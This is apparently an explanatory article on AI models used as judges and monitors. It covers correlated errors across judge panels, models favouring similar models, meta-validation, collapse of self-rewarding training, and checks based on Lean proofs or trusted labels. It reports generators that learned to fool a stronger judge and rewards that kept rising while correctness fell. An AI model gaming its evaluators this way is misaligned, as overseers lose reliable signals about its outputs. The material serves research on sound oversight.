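Suppose three judges each accept 20% of bad outputs. If their errors are independent, all three accept only 0.2³, or 0.8%, of bad outputs. Now suppose that 10% of bad outputs fool every judge, and that each judge errs independently on one in nine of the rest. Each judge still accepts 20% of bad outputs, but all three now accept 10.1%. Adding more judges can't bring this below 10%, and measuring each judge separately would not reveal the difference.

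Real judges are closer to the second case. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and the majority label counted as correct. Kohli measured how strongly the judges' errors were correlated, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that two judges always err on the same items. A standard formula from survey statistics turns the average correlation into a number of independent votes:

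effective votes = number of judges / [1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation]

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes. With the same average correlation, five judges would be equivalent to about 1.95 independent votes, and even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. With the same individual error rates but independent errors, the majority vote would have been right on about 94%. All nine judges gave the same label to 319 items, and 9.1% of these labels were wrong. If the judges' errors were independent, they would almost never all make the same mistake.

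On two similar datasets and on RewardBench, a test of choosing the better of two answers, the best single judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points. But finding the best judge requires labels, so a panel can still be a sensible choice for a developer who has none. A panel may also beat the average judge even when it loses to the best one.

Part of the correlation could come from the task. People often disagree about these sentences, so some of the judges' shared "errors" may be reasonable minority readings. Such disagreement can't fully explain the correlation, because the nine judges were worth only 2.67 independent votes on items where at least 80% of people agreed, and 1.99 on RewardBench, where the correct choice is fixed. The results cover only classification and preference tasks, and judges might be more independent when they assess long answers or code.

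The obvious remedies helped little. Judges from the same developer had an average correlation of about 0.44, slightly above the 0.39 for judges from different developers, and the three most similar pairs each combined judges from different developers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had a correlation of 0.60. Keeping only the best judge from each developer reduced the panel's worth to 1.93 votes. Asking the judges to reason in writing made their errors more alike and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting, except for one unstable method, which helped on one dataset and hurt on another. *Checking the Checkers* cites a different method that beat majority voting on most benchmarks, but nobody has tested either approach as a source of training rewards.

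Kohli's result is consistent with the earlier finding that monitors from a different family than the generator bring the largest gains. The earlier finding is about whether a monitor repeats the generator's mistakes, whereas Kohli measured whether monitors repeat one another's. A developer can therefore benefit from one well-chosen monitor from another family but gain little by adding eight more.

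### Similar models as overseers

Models also judge similar models too kindly. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity as agreement beyond what the models' accuracy would produce by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each get 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions right. If their errors were independent, they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%, of the questions. If they actually agree on 84%, they exceed that level by 0.16 out of a possible 0.32, so their similarity is 0.5. The full measure also uses the probabilities each model gives to the possible answers, and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

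Excluding a judge model's own answers from a comparison doesn't make the comparison fair, because judges also favor other models similar to themselves. Goel and colleagues had nine language models mark answers by 39 models to difficult questions without seeing the answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, including models from other developers, and this held after they allowed for differences in accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, marked 71% of the answers from its small relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

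In 12 pairs of models, a larger model trained on labels from a small one and improved by an average of 7.4 percentage points across 15 tasks. It tended to gain more on tasks where the two models had made different mistakes before training. A monitor's labels seem to improve a generator most when they contain information that the generator lacks.

Monitors whose errors are independent may be getting harder to find. Among 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. The study tested models from 2024 and earlier on multiple-choice questions and did not establish what caused the correlation, but Kohli's results with somewhat newer models are similar. Anyone choosing a second monitor should label a few hundred outputs and compare which ones each candidate gets wrong, because picking a model from a different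 developer does little to ensure that its errors are independent.

### Who checks the meta-validator?

A developer can audit a meta-validator like a monitor, by comparing its ratings with those of experts on a sample. A third model could assess the meta-validator, but then someone would have to check the third model. Each added level helps only if it has an easier task than the level below or information the lower level lacks. DeepSeek's meta-validator had both advantages at first, because it checked specific objections and had learned from expert ratings. In the later rounds, when automatic labels had replaced the experts, it depended more on having an easier task.

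A stronger judge isn't necessarily an independent check. *Checking the Checkers* describes a study in which generators trained against reasoning judges learned to write answers that also fooled the more capable judge meant to measure the answers' true quality. On the creative writing part of one benchmark, these generators had a win rate of 89.6%.

The clearest evidence of what happens without an outside check comes from generators that reward themselves. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) studied a method in which the generator answers each question many times and every answer that matches the most common one earns a reward. This resembles a panel made of copies of the generator, with no separate monitor, so the experiment shows the danger of having no outside check in its most extreme form.

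The method works surprisingly well at first. *Checking the Checkers* cites a study in which 92% of the rewards were correct at the start of training, even though only 37% of the majority answers were. For example, if all eight answers to a hard question are wrong and the most common one appears twice, those two earn a reward they shouldn't, but the other six correctly earn nothing, so six of the eight rewards are right. But each update makes the common wrong answer more common, and once all eight answers are the same wrong one, every reward is wrong.

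In a run by He and colleagues, training on the majority answer initially matched or beat training on the correct answers. According to *Checking the Checkers*, the share of correct rewards then fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps, while the reward kept rising. He and colleagues tried many settings and several other rewards based on the model's own confidence. Nearly all the runs eventually got worse, and even the most stable settings collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

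They explain this by showing mathematically that such rewards strengthen whatever the model already prefers. Under their assumptions, a model trained on one question ends up always giving the answer that was most common at the start. When they trained a small model on 25 single problems with a confidence reward, its answer switched between right and wrong in only three cases. In the other 22, the model became surer of its original answer. Training on very small sets of problems did not cause a general collapse and could improve answers to other problems, so the method still has uses.

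Average accuracy can also hide the damage. In another study in the survey, single-attempt accuracy stayed flat or rose, but the models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of the problems and gained the ability to solve only 0.7%.

### A proof checker or a few trusted labels

A small amount of outside checking can prevent much of this. In *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026), the generator writes eight answers to each question, and the system tries to prove only the most common one, using the proof checker Lean. If the proof succeeds, every answer that matches the proved one earns a reward. The system therefore attempts one proof per question instead of one for every different answer.

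The table compares four ways of rewarding the generator, using average scores on nine benchmarks of mathematics, code and general ability.

| Reward during training | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match with the correct answer | 35.56 | 31.53 | 43.90 |
| Majority answer, with the Lean check | 35.40 | 31.85 | 43.90 |
| Approval by a language model judge | 33.98 | 30.88 | 41.61 |
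| Majority answer, with no check | 32.64 | 30.92 | 41.42 |

The Lean check did about as well as an answer key, although not all the answers it confirmed were correct: 84.5% were, compared with 75.9% of those the language model judge approved. Chen and colleagues attribute the wrong confirmations to the steps before Lean runs, such as having another model translate the question and answer into Lean's language.

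When the proof attempt fails, the answer may be wrong, or the system may have failed to prove a correct one. Chen and colleagues then give the majority answer almost no reward or penalty and favour the more popular of the remaining answers. If five of eight answers are 12, two are 15 and one is 9, the rewards are about −0.002 for each 12, +0.11 for each 15 and −0.20 for the 9. This lets the generator keep learning without becoming more confident in the unproved majority answer.

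Chen and colleagues also tried rewarding the majority answer whenever the proof failed, and report that this did worse than majority voting with no check. But as the paper describes them, the two methods are identical, because the majority answer gets the same reward whether or not the proof succeeds. Yet their average scores differed by 0.4 to 7.3 points, which suggests large variation between training runs or an unreported difference in the setup. Either explanation makes the gaps of one to three points in the table less certain.

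Trusted labels can take the place of a proof checker. *Checking the Checkers* reports that obtaining correct answers for 20% of the problems prevented a collapse when the researchers chose the problems carefully, but not when they chose them at random. Even a poor outside check can help if the developer uses it to weight answers rather than discard them. In another study, only 25% to 39% of the answers that a tool-based verifier confirmed were correct. Giving the confirmed answers extra weight in the vote still improved training with all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, whereas discarding the unconfirmed answers made training worse.

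One way to choose which outputs get a trusted label is to pick those on which a panel of judges disagrees. In Kohli's main test, the judges disagreed on 681 of the 1,000 items, and the majority was wrong on about 251 of those. It was also wrong on 29 of the 319 unanimous items. An expert who reviewed only the disputed items could correct about 90% of the panel's mistakes but would never see the other 29. A generator trained on the panel's verdicts could learn those 29 errors, and disagreement among the judges would not reveal them, so some of the expert's time should go to a random sample of the unanimous items.
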